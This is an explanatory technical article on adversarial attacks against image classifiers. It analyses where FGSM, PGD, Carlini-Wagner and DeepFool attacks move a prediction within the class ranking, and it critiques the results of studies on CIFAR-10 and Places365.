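# Where adversarial attacks move a classifier's prediction in its own class ranking, and what that says about the attacker

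## Class rankings, attacks and attacker access

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of vehicle. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier misclassify it. Often a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which made the network GoogLeNet classify it as a gibbon.

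Most research on adversarial attacks measures how often they make a classifier wrong, while fewer studies examine which wrong class it predicts. Classifiers score every class for every image, so that wrong class already had a rank before the attack. In several experiments, it usually ranked near the top, from second to fifth among hundreds of classes. These experiments differ considerably in what the attacker knew, how much the attacker could change and what the attacker was trying to achieve. Whether they show that attackers can do little worse than swap the right class for a near miss depends on those conditions.

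### From an image to a ranking

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: for $m$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $p_i$ sum to 1. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so sorting all the classes by logit or by probability gives the same order. This order is the ranking. The top class is the classifier's prediction, and the second is the runner-up.

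For a worked case, take CMKL University's *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, a tutorial based on an example from PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. The input is one photograph of a dog. The classifier is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection that serves as a standard benchmark. These five classes come out on top:

| Rank | Class | Probability | Logit gap to Samoyed |
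|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Samoyed | 0.885 | 0 |
| 2 | Arctic fox | 0.046 | 2.96 |
| 3 | White wolf | 0.044 | 3.00 |
| 4 | Pomeranian | 0.006 | 5.06 |
| 5 | Great Pyrenees | 0.005 | 5.25 |

The other 995 classes share the remaining 1.5%. The last column is calculated from the probabilities, since under softmax the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$. An attacker who wants "Arctic fox" has to close a logit gap of about 3, and one who wants "Great Pyrenees" a gap of about 5¼. How much the pixels must change to close a given gap also depends on how strongly the scores respond to pixel changes, which varies by class. Arctic fox and white wolf have nearly equal probabilities here, and a slightly different crop of the photo might well swap them, so the difference between second and third place on a single image means little.

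Suppose someone perturbs this photograph and ResNet-18 then predicts "Pomeranian". Pomeranian is the landing class, the class predicted after the attack. Its landing rank is 4 because it was fourth in the ranking of the unperturbed photograph. If the prediction had been "Arctic fox", the landing rank would have been 2, the lowest that a changed prediction can have. The perturbation may also reorder the other classes, but landing rank depends only on the original ranking. When an attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another, landing rank could be based on either network's original ranking. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) uses the ranking from the network under attack.

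Rankings also matter when there is no attacker, because many systems show or score a list of candidates. Top-k accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the k highest-ranked classes. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, report that ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the network above, has a top-1 accuracy of 54.25% and a top-5 accuracy of 84.98% on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. This difference makes a list of five much more useful to a user than the first answer alone.

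Landing rank is the rank that the newly predicted class held before the perturbation. It is easy to confuse with top-5 accuracy under attack, which measures how often the true class is still in the top five afterward. An attack could land on the runner-up every time and still push the true class down to fiftieth place.

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the adversary's knowledge, capabilities and goals. For attacks on classifiers, these correspond to access to the model, a perturbation budget and the outcome that counts as success.

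White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show whether a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a given score. With query access, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the outputs. These may be labels alone or labels with the model's confidences, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). The difference matters a lot to an attacker trying to steer a ranking. A transfer attack can work without queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and uses it on the victim, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

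According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common because they permit the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against attackers with less access, but not the reverse.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much an attacker's access to a network matters. The paper describes a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that was trained on perturbed images so that it would resist attack (adversarial training). The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. An attack that used the network's own gradients cut this to 50.0%. The same attack with the same budget cut accuracy to 64.2% when it was computed on an independently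 trained copy and then transferred, and only to 86.0% when the copy had no adversarial training.

The budget caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to all the colour values in the image. Researchers usually measure that size with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale these to between 0 and 1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range.

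Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm, so a budget in one norm cannot simply replace a budget in the other. An input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of about 0.03 and an $L_2$ distance of about 12, while switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives a distance of 1 in both norms.

Budgets also vary between studies that share a norm. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) limited most of their ImageNet experiments to 16/255 because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed 38/255 in one of their two attacks because they needed many perturbations that would transfer. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker, which all these studies assume,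 a highly limited model of real threats, useful mainly because it is precise.

The attacker's goal is the part of the threat model that bears most directly on the landing class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which for the dog photograph means any class except "Samoyed". A targeted attack succeeds only with a class the attacker picked beforehand, such as "airliner". An attacker may also care about more than first place. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) presents an attack with query access whose untargeted form pushes the true class out of the first K places. On one photograph of a cicada, the version for K = 1 moved cicada to second place, behind dragonfly, and the version for K = 4 moved it to fifth, behind dragonfly, damselfly, lacewing and fly. The most demanding goal of this kind is a whole ordering, where the attacker fixes in advance which class should come first, which second,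 and so on.

### Three standard attacks

Three methods recur throughout the experiments on landing classes. All of them need gradients, from the victim itself or from a surrogate.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker starts from the loss $L$, the quantity that training makes small, which for most classifiers is $-\ln p_y$ for the true class $y$. The gradient shows, for each colour value, which direction raises the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign and spends the whole budget $\epsilon$ at once:

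$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

With a budget of 8/255, a value stored in the file as 120 becomes 128 or 112. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints the untargeted and targeted formulas side by side. The targeted version differs only in using the target $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracting the step instead of adding it. Since "FGSM" in the description of an experiment can mean either version, a reader cannot tell the attacker's goal from the method's name.

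Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. After each step it projects the image back into the budget, which for the $L_\infty$ norm means resetting any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point inside the budget. FGSM reduced the accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 56.1%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.8% with the same access and budget. Testing with only a single-step attack can therefore understate what an attacker can do.

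The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem around. Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible within it, the attacker fixes a target class $t$ and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. In the $L_2$ version of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

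where $Z(\cdot)_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The inner difference is the lead of the strongest rival over the target. For the dog photograph with Pomeranian as the target it starts at 5.06, the gap in the table, and falls to zero when Pomeranian draws level with the leader. The constant $\kappa$ sets a margin by which the target should win. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0, and Ozbulak and colleagues to 20. The constant $c$ weighs success against size, and the attacker finds a suitable value by binary search. The result is a distance, which anyone can compare with a budget afterwards.

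### From the landing class to the attacker's reach

Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71% of the perturbed images that fooled another ImageNet model landed in that model's original top five. On Places365, Li and colleagues tested the older network AlexNet and found 58% for untargeted FGSM and 97% for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest class boundary. These shares are far above chance. If attacks were spread evenly over the wrong classes, 0.4% would land in second to fifth place on ImageNet and 1.1% on Places365. On CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes per image, the figure would be 44%, so the share that lands on the runner-up is more informative for ten-class data. Most known measurements of landing rank date from 2021 and 2022 and used models of that time, and newer classifiers may well give different percentages.

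Most attacks land in the top five, and the question is whether this means an attacker can reach only the top five. An attacker's reach is the set of classes, or of orderings, that the attacker can bring about with a given level of access and a given budget. If reach were limited to the top five, the owner of the dog classifier could tell in advance that an attacked Samoyed might pass for a fox or a wolf, but never for an airliner. The limit fails for some images, since 29% of the landings in the ImageNet study fell outside the top five, but it might still hold for the typical image.

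*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) points out that targeted attacks generally need larger distortions and more time than untargeted ones. A budget that is enough to reach a class near the original prediction in the ranking could therefore be too small to reach a distant one.

An untargeted attack returns one class per image, but an attacker's reach is the set of all classes they could make the classifier predict. Kurakin and colleagues observe that untargeted FGSM and its iterated form only raise the loss of the correct class and do not specify which wrong class replaces it. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result. On that description, the class returned is roughly the easiest one to reach, and it does not limit which others the attacker could reach.

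Suppose two networks rank the classes identically for the dog photograph. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move the first network's prediction only to Arctic fox or white wolf, but can move the second's to any of the 999 wrong classes. Arctic fox needs the smallest change on both networks, so an untargeted attack that finds the smallest sufficient change lands there both times, at landing rank 2. Repeating the attack on ten thousand photographs with the same property would produce the same statistics for both networks, although an attacker with a particular target in mind could do far more harm to the second.

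Telling such networks apart requires an attack that targets a distant class or a particular ordering, with access and budget held fixed. A successful attack shows that the target can be reached for that image. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better attack may succeed where PGD or CW did not. Only a mathematical proof about the classifier can rule a class out.

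## CIFAR-10: why untargeted attacks favour the runner-up

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 include cat, dog, horse, ship and truck. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, ran an untargeted attack, 20 steps of PGD, on a network with ordinary training. Under attack, the network classified over 40% of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put 11% of the dogs in each. Hou and colleagues then repeated the attack on a network trained with extra weight on easily confused classes, and that network still classified 30.6% of the dogs as cats.

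These percentages describe pairs of classes, not single images. The runner-up for some dog photographs is presumably horse or deer, so counting the dogs that became cats doesn't measure landing rank. The count does show that attacks land on some classes far more often than others. Hou and colleagues found this surprising, since an untargeted attack can in theory push an image in any direction. But the loss that PGD increases already favours some wrong classes over others, as a short calculation shows.

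### The pull of each wrong class

PGD increases $L = -\ln p_y$, the cross-entropy loss. Writing $p_y$ out with the softmax formula gives $L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient with respect to the image $x$ is then

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_x z_j$$

which is the form that appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. All the probabilities sum to 1, so $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. That makes it possible to share out the true-class term among the wrong classes:

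$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each bracket is the direction in which class $j$ gains on the true class fastest. The attack adds these directions, weighting each by the probability the classifier currently gives class $j$. If the classifier is right about the unperturbed image, the runner-up is the most probable wrong class, so its direction gets the largest weight.

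Take a photograph of a dog for which the classifier gives dog 0.70, cat 0.25 and truck 0.05, and ignore the other seven classes. The gradient is

$$0.25\,(\nabla z_{\text{cat}} - \nabla z_{\text{dog}}) + 0.05\,(\nabla z_{\text{truck}} - \nabla z_{\text{dog}})$$

and cat gets five times truck's weight. The preference is not always for one class. For the Samoyed photograph, Arctic fox and white wolf have almost the same probability and between them nearly four fifths of the total weight.

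Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, which strengthens the preference for the runner-up. In the dog example, the attack changes each colour value in the direction that raises cat's score relative to dog's, unless that change lowers truck's score relative to dog's by more than five times as much. Truck has no effect on the sign for most colour values unless its gradient is much larger than cat's.

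Hou and colleagues state the result somewhat differently. In their notation the logit of class $j$ is the product of a weight vector $w_j$ and the embedding $h$, the list of features that the network's last hidden layer computes for the image. Their Lemma 1 gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = \Big[\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, w_j\Big] \nabla_x h$$

without the true-class term. The full expression has $w_j - w_y$ in place of $w_j$. Their proof derives the missing term and then removes it by assuming an oracle model, one that gives the true class a probability of exactly 1. Under that assumption every other $p_j$ is 0 as well, and the whole gradient vanishes. Nor is the term negligible when $p_y$ is merely close to 1, because its coefficient, $1 - p_y$, always equals the coefficients of all the wrong classes put together. In the dog example it is 0.30, against 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck.

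The main claim still holds after the correction, because the wrong classes keep the same weights relative to each other. But the lemma omits the fact that an attacker gains nothing from raising cat's score if dog's score rises equally, which affects which class is nearest.

Hou and colleagues call a wrong class a hard-class pair of an image if its weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the image's embedding. In the three ordinarily trained networks they examined, ranking classes by the angle between these two vectors comes close to ranking them by logit. A logit depends on that angle and on the lengths of the two vectors. Within each network, the lengths of the ten weight vectors differ by at most about 7%, so the class with the smallest angle usually has the highest logit.

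The strength of the preference also depends on the scale of the logits, so two classifiers with identical decisions can give different landing statistics under the same attack. Dividing every logit in the dog example by 10 changes neither the ranking nor the classifier's decision on any image, but cat's weight is then only about 1.2 times truck's. Multiplying the original logits by 10 makes cat's weight nearly ten million times truck's, but both weights are so small that the gradient almost disappears. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against it because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

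### How the lead grows from step to step

PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so a class that has gained probability gets a larger weight in the next step. We can continue the dog example by hand if we assume that the logits change linearly with the image, that the difference vectors $\nabla z_{\text{cat}} - \nabla z_{\text{dog}}$ and $\nabla z_{\text{truck}} - \nabla z_{\text{dog}}$ are at right angles and have length 1, and that each step is twice the gradient. This is plain gradient ascent, without the sign operation or a budget.

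| After step | Dog | Cat | Truck | Cat's weight relative to truck's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 36 |

The prediction changes to cat at the second step. By the third, the attack is in practice a targeted attack on cat, although nobody chose that target. Further steps mainly make the classifier more confident in cat, so the extra steps of an iterated attack do not by themselves make the resulting predictions more varied.

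Some untargeted attacks have this preference in full from the start. Croce and Hein discuss an untargeted loss based on the Carlini-Wagner attack,

$$L_{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The gradient of this loss contains only the true class and whichever wrong class currently leads. For the dog photograph, the leading wrong class is cat, and truck doesn't affect the gradient until it overtakes cat. In their comparison on adversarially trained models and other defences, a version of PGD with momentum reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with this one. Concentrating on the leading wrong class evidently doesn't hurt an attacker who wants any error, though part of the difference may come from vanishing cross-entropy gradients.

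### Which class is nearest

A class can have the largest weight in the gradient without being the class that needs the smallest perturbation. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the smallest perturbation directly. For a linear classifier, the images on which class $k$ ties with the true class form a flat boundary, and the distance from the image $x$ to that boundary is

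$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2}$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator is how much of the gap closes per unit of movement in the best direction. The nearest class is the one with the smallest $d_k$, and the shortest perturbation goes straight to its boundary:

$$\delta = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2^2}\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

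In the dog example, the gap is $\ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03$ for cat and $\ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64$ for truck. If both gradient differences have length 1, these gaps are also the distances, so the runner-up, cat, is nearest. Truck is nearer if its gradient difference is more than about 2.56 times as long as cat's. At three times the length, truck is at distance 0.88, compared with 1.03 for cat.

The weight vectors suggest how the lengths could differ by that much. Suppose that all of them have length 1, that the vectors for dog and cat have a cosine of 0.9, and that the vector for truck is at right angles to the one for dog. Then $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ has a length of 0.45 and $w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ a length of 1.41, 3.2 times as long. These are lengths in embedding space, and the rest of the network can stretch or shrink them on the way back to the pixels. Still, the similarity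 that gives cat a high score on photographs of dogs also makes cat's score hard to raise without raising dog's, and Lemma 1 includes only the first effect.

The two kinds of attack can also push the same image into different classes. Suppose the difference vectors are still at right angles, but truck's is three times as long as cat's, so that truck's boundary is nearest. An attack that follows the first cross-entropy gradient in a straight line still crosses cat's boundary first, because cat has the larger weight. An attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time reaches truck first, because truck gains probability faster and its weight grows accordingly. Recomputing the gradient therefore favours the class that is catching up fastest, which is usually but not always the runner-up.

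Neural networks are not linear, so DeepFool works in steps. At each step, it computes the gap and the gradient difference for each wrong class at the current image, treats the classifier as linear, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the prediction changes. The class it moves towards may change between steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. They note that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

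In practice, DeepFool seems to come close to finding the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. On a Network In Network classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image vector. An earlier and much slower optimisation method needed 2.4%. FGSM needed 12%, with its step size set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images. For many images, an FGSM perturbation that large goes well past the nearest boundary and may move the image into a class other than the nearest one.

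Which class is nearest can also depend on the norm. If the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget, the denominator of $d_k$ becomes the $L_1$ norm of the gradient difference, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose both gradient differences have an $L_2$ length of 1, but cat's has 100 equal entries of 0.1 and truck's has 1,600 equal entries of 0.025. The $L_1$ norms are then 10 and 40. Under $L_2$ cat is nearest, as before. Under $L_\infty$ truck is nearest, at a distance of 0.066 against 0.103 for cat, because that norm measures only the largest change to any colour value, however many values change.

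Hou and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's description of an untargeted attack as a search for the closest class. The description fits DeepFool better than PGD, which never compares distances, but even DeepFool may not test every class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, lists the number of classes to test as a setting that the user can change. On a dataset with hundreds of classes, an implementation that tests only the highest-scoring ones would give low landing ranks partly because it excludes the rest.

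The runner-up has the smallest gap, so it is the nearest class unless another class has a gradient difference long enough to make up for its larger gap. The further the runner-up is ahead of another class, the longer that class's gradient difference must be relative to the runner-up's. The runner-up is therefore often the nearest class, but not necessarily. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) presents an attack that exploits the exceptions.

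### Training against the likely landing class

If an attack on a dog photograph will probably change the prediction to cat, a defender can concentrate on separating dogs from cats. Hou and colleagues take this approach in self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), which changes both parts of the training loss, the one that rewards correct answers and the one that rewards stable answers under attack.

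For the accuracy part, SPAT fixes the length of each weight vector at 1 and the length of the embedding at a constant, 5 by default. The logit of class $j$ is then $5\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of class $j$. SPAT multiplies the logit of the true class $y$ by $1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta$ and the logit of each wrong class $j$ by $\cos\theta_j + \beta$, with $\beta = 0.2$.

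For a dog photograph with cosines of 0.8 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 0.1 for truck, the logits are 4, 2.5 and 0.5. The usual loss is only 0.23 because dog is well ahead. After each logit is multiplied by its factor, the logits are 1.6, 1.75 and 0.15, and the loss rises to 0.87. This higher loss makes training keep pushing dog and cat apart. The method is called "self-paced" because the factors change as the angles change.

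The stability part compares the probabilities $f_j$ for the clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$. To the usual penalty for a difference between the two sets of probabilities, SPAT adds

$$\sum_j \Big[f_j(x)\,\ln\frac{f_j(x)}{f_j(x')}\Big]^2$$

The penalty is meant to keep an image's near and distant classes the same before and after the attack. Because the formula squares $f_j(x)$, classes near the top of the ranking count for much more than the rest. If the probabilities of cat and truck both halve, cat at 0.25 contributes 25 times as much as truck at 0.05. The penalty therefore does little to keep distant classes where they were.

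Hou and colleagues compared SPAT with earlier forms of adversarial training on ResNet-18, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and white-box access. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training, and GAIRAT, another variant, gives more weight to images close to a class boundary.

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
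|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 84.35 | 46.70 | 48.62 | 46.90 |
| TRADES | 82.12 | 51.82 | 49.96 | 47.32 |
| MART | 83.08 | 54.87 | 51.23 | 47.87 |
| GAIRAT | 83.14 | 54.85 | 40.73 | 35.90 |
| SPAT | 84.08 | 58.33 | 50.60 | 48.09 |

Against PGD, SPAT is 6.5 percentage points better than TRADES. Against AutoAttack, it is 0.8 points better than TRADES and 0.2 points better than MART. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because PGD alone often overstates robustness. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and some of these attacks target several classes in turn. When Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 published models, 13 scored more than 10 points below the accuracy reported in their papers.

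The AutoAttack figures are the most reliable ones for SPAT, and they show a small gain at best. Hou and colleagues report standard deviations that are typically below 0.5 points over four runs, so the lead over MART could be chance. Oddly, the network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues has 46.90% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 45.73% under 100 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. A difference of one point in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

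Experiments with parts of SPAT switched off show where its gain against PGD came from. The complete method reached 59.56% in these runs, against 51.82% without any of the new parts. Removing the self-paced factors from the accuracy part lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing them from the stability part lowered it by 3.4. Fixing the vector lengths, an existing technique, added 2.8 points by itself. Putting extra weight on separating hard classes, the component that follows most directly from the discovery about those classes, contributed the least.

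The fall from over 40% to 30.6% in the share of all dog images that become cats is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The SPAT network resists PGD on 58% of the test set, so fewer dogs become cats partly because fewer dogs change class at all. If the attack succeeded on dogs at the average rate, cats would account for almost three quarters of the successes. The true rate for dogs is probably higher, which would lower that share, but nothing here indicates that the attack stopped favouring cat.

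On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, Hou and colleagues report 54.92% under AutoAttack for SPAT and 53.40% for TRADES, though they copied the TRADES figure from another paper. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 51.75% for its own run of TRADES on the same kind of network. The two TRADES figures differ by 1.65 points, more than the 1.52 points between SPAT and TRADES in the first comparison. The 2024 paper also lists a strengthened version of TRADES at 57.10%, higher than SPAT. Independent tests of SPAT are hard to find.

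Methods that reweight the training data often show a large gain against PGD that mostly disappears under stronger attacks. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that GAIRAT and a similar method do relatively poorly against CW and AutoAttack, and suggests that they reduce the influence of less vulnerable examples too much. SPAT reweights classes instead of images, but a similar explanation could apply, since a network with extra training against the likely landing class may remain weak in directions to which PGD gives little weight. Nobody seems to have tested this for SPAT. A direct test would run targeted attacks towards each of the nine wrong classes before and after SPAT training.

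Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, found that untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 moved CIFAR-10 images into some classes much more often than others in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The images most often moved into the classes on which the network was least robust. Cat is the weakest class in such networks. This suggests a second reason why dogs become cats, besides their resemblance, which is that attacked images from many classes may tend to be classified as cats. This cannot fully explain the result in the ordinarily trained network, where cats became dogs about as often as dogs became cats.

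Sun and colleagues train the network to give more even probabilities to images close to a class boundary, so that no class is favoured as a destination. This is nearly the opposite of SPAT, which gives the likely landing class more weight. They also adapt the strength of the training attack to each image. They report that accuracy on the worst class rose by 5 to 10 points across three datasets. But their main evaluation used 20 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the kind of test that made SPAT look better than it was.

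*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a defence that uses this tendency of untargeted attacks to trap them. The classifier gets an additional dummy class for each real one, and training makes the dummy the easiest class for an attack to reach. If an attacked dog lands in the dummy class for dogs, the system answers "dog". An attacker could try to avoid the trap by aiming for another class. In a test, targeted PGD aimed at random real classes or at dummy classes did less damage than untargeted PGD. But a random real class is often a distant one, so an attacker who knew about the trap would do better to aim at the nearest real class, such as cat for a photograph of a dog.

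## Places365: how often the new label was already in the top five

Places365 has 365 classes, such as bedroom, beach and airport terminal, so chance can explain far fewer landings on the runner-up than it can on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues attacked three networks trained on Places365, with white-box access to each, and recorded the landing ranks for untargeted FGSM and DeepFool. The figures are percentages of landings.

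| Attack | Network | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | AlexNet | 29.90 | 13.82 | 8.54 | 5.98 | 58.24 |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.85 | 16.68 | 9.35 | 6.50 | 70.38 |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.10 | 17.02 | 9.61 | 6.14 | 73.87 |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.40 | 13.83 | 4.68 | 2.77 | 94.68 (printed as 97.14) |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.11 | 17.11 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 94.74 |
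| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.79 | 18.42 | 5.26 | 2.63 | 92.10 |
| Random wrong class | any | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

The last row shows the rates for a random choice, 1/364 for each place and 4/364 for the four together. On ResNet-50, untargeted FGSM landed on the runner-up about 150 times as often as a random choice would. Landings become gradually less frequent further down the ranking. The 26% outside the top five are spread over 360 classes, an average of 0.07% per class, while the fifth-ranked class received 6%.

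DeepFool's stronger tendency to land on the runner-up fits its method, which moves toward the nearest boundary, while FGSM combines the influence of every wrong class. But part of the difference may come from the number of classes DeepFool was set to test. One study of ImageNet classifiers, discussed below, limited it to the ten most likely. Li and colleagues used a public implementation and don't say how many classes it tested. If it was ten, about 40% of the new labels would fall in second to fifth place by chance alone.

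They also give no perturbation budget for FGSM. The same five researchers had attacked the same kinds of network a year or two earlier, in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues, 2020). There they used "FGSM" for the iterated form, with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps. The later experiments may have used something similar.

### How far to trust the DeepFool figures

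The printed percentages suggest that the DeepFool rows come from very few photographs, though Li and colleagues don't mention a small sample. The four ResNet-50 figures match 25, 7, 2 and 1 out of 38. A random percentage with two decimals would match a whole number of 38ths about once in 260 tries, so four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The ResNet-18 figures match 51, 13, 4 and 4 out of 76, and the AlexNet figures fit a sample of 470. Larger samples could produce the same percentages only if all their counts happened to reduce to these fractions. No sample of under 100 photographs fits any of the FGSM rows.

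The DeepFool sample for ResNet-50 has 38 photographs, perhaps because DeepFool is slow. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 79% for the runner-up's share, and from about 79% to 97% for second to fifth place. Both intervals are far above chance, but the sample is too small to support a comparison between networks. The runner-up's share seems to fall from AlexNet to ResNet-50 under DeepFool and to rise under FGSM, but the fall is well within sampling error.

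The percentages for AlexNet's four ranks add up to 94.68%, but the printed total is 97.14%. That total equals 34/35, so one guess is that it was left over from an earlier, smaller run. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Publications* list, the paper takes up five pages in the proceedings of the 2021 International Conference on Image Processing. This short length may be why so many details of the set-up are missing.

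A third oddity is that ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 54.25% on the unperturbed photographs to 42.54% after DeepFool. DeepFool tries to change the network's first answer, whether or not that answer was right. If it had succeeded on every photograph, all the originally correct answers would now be wrong, and the 42.54% would have to come from the 45.75% that the network had misclassified. DeepFool would then have accidentally corrected 93% of the network's mistakes. This is hard to believe, because DeepFool nearly always moves the prediction to a class in the original top five, and in a third of those mistakes the true class was not in the top five.

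The more likely explanation is that many labels never changed. Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues ran DeepFool on ResNet-50 with 3,000 photographs from 60 privacy-sensitive Places365 classes, and only 19.2% were classified correctly afterwards. If that is roughly the accuracy when every label changes, at least 23% of the labels in the later study stayed the same, and more if some of the unchanged labels were wrong to begin with. The paper defines an adversarial example as having a changed label, so the rank table presumably leaves out the failures and describes only the photographs on which DeepFool succeeded, which may be easier to attack.

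### What remains of the candidate list

An attack that replaces the top prediction with another highly ranked class may do little harm to someone who uses the top five predictions. DeepFool lowered ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy only from 84.98% to 82.59%, though images whose predicted label did not change inflate the second figure. Untargeted FGSM lowered top-5 accuracy to 64.06% and top-1 accuracy to 16.72%. When Li and colleagues aimed FGSM at the class the network ranked last, top-5 accuracy fell to 0.70%. DeepFool had little effect on top-5 accuracy because it stops near the boundary it has just crossed, where the original prediction normally ranks second.

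An untargeted attack can also correct a classifier's mistakes. If FGSM changed every label, the 16.72% means that more than a third of ResNet-50's original mistakes became correct answers. The true class often ranked second in those cases, and attacking the wrong first answer moved it to first.

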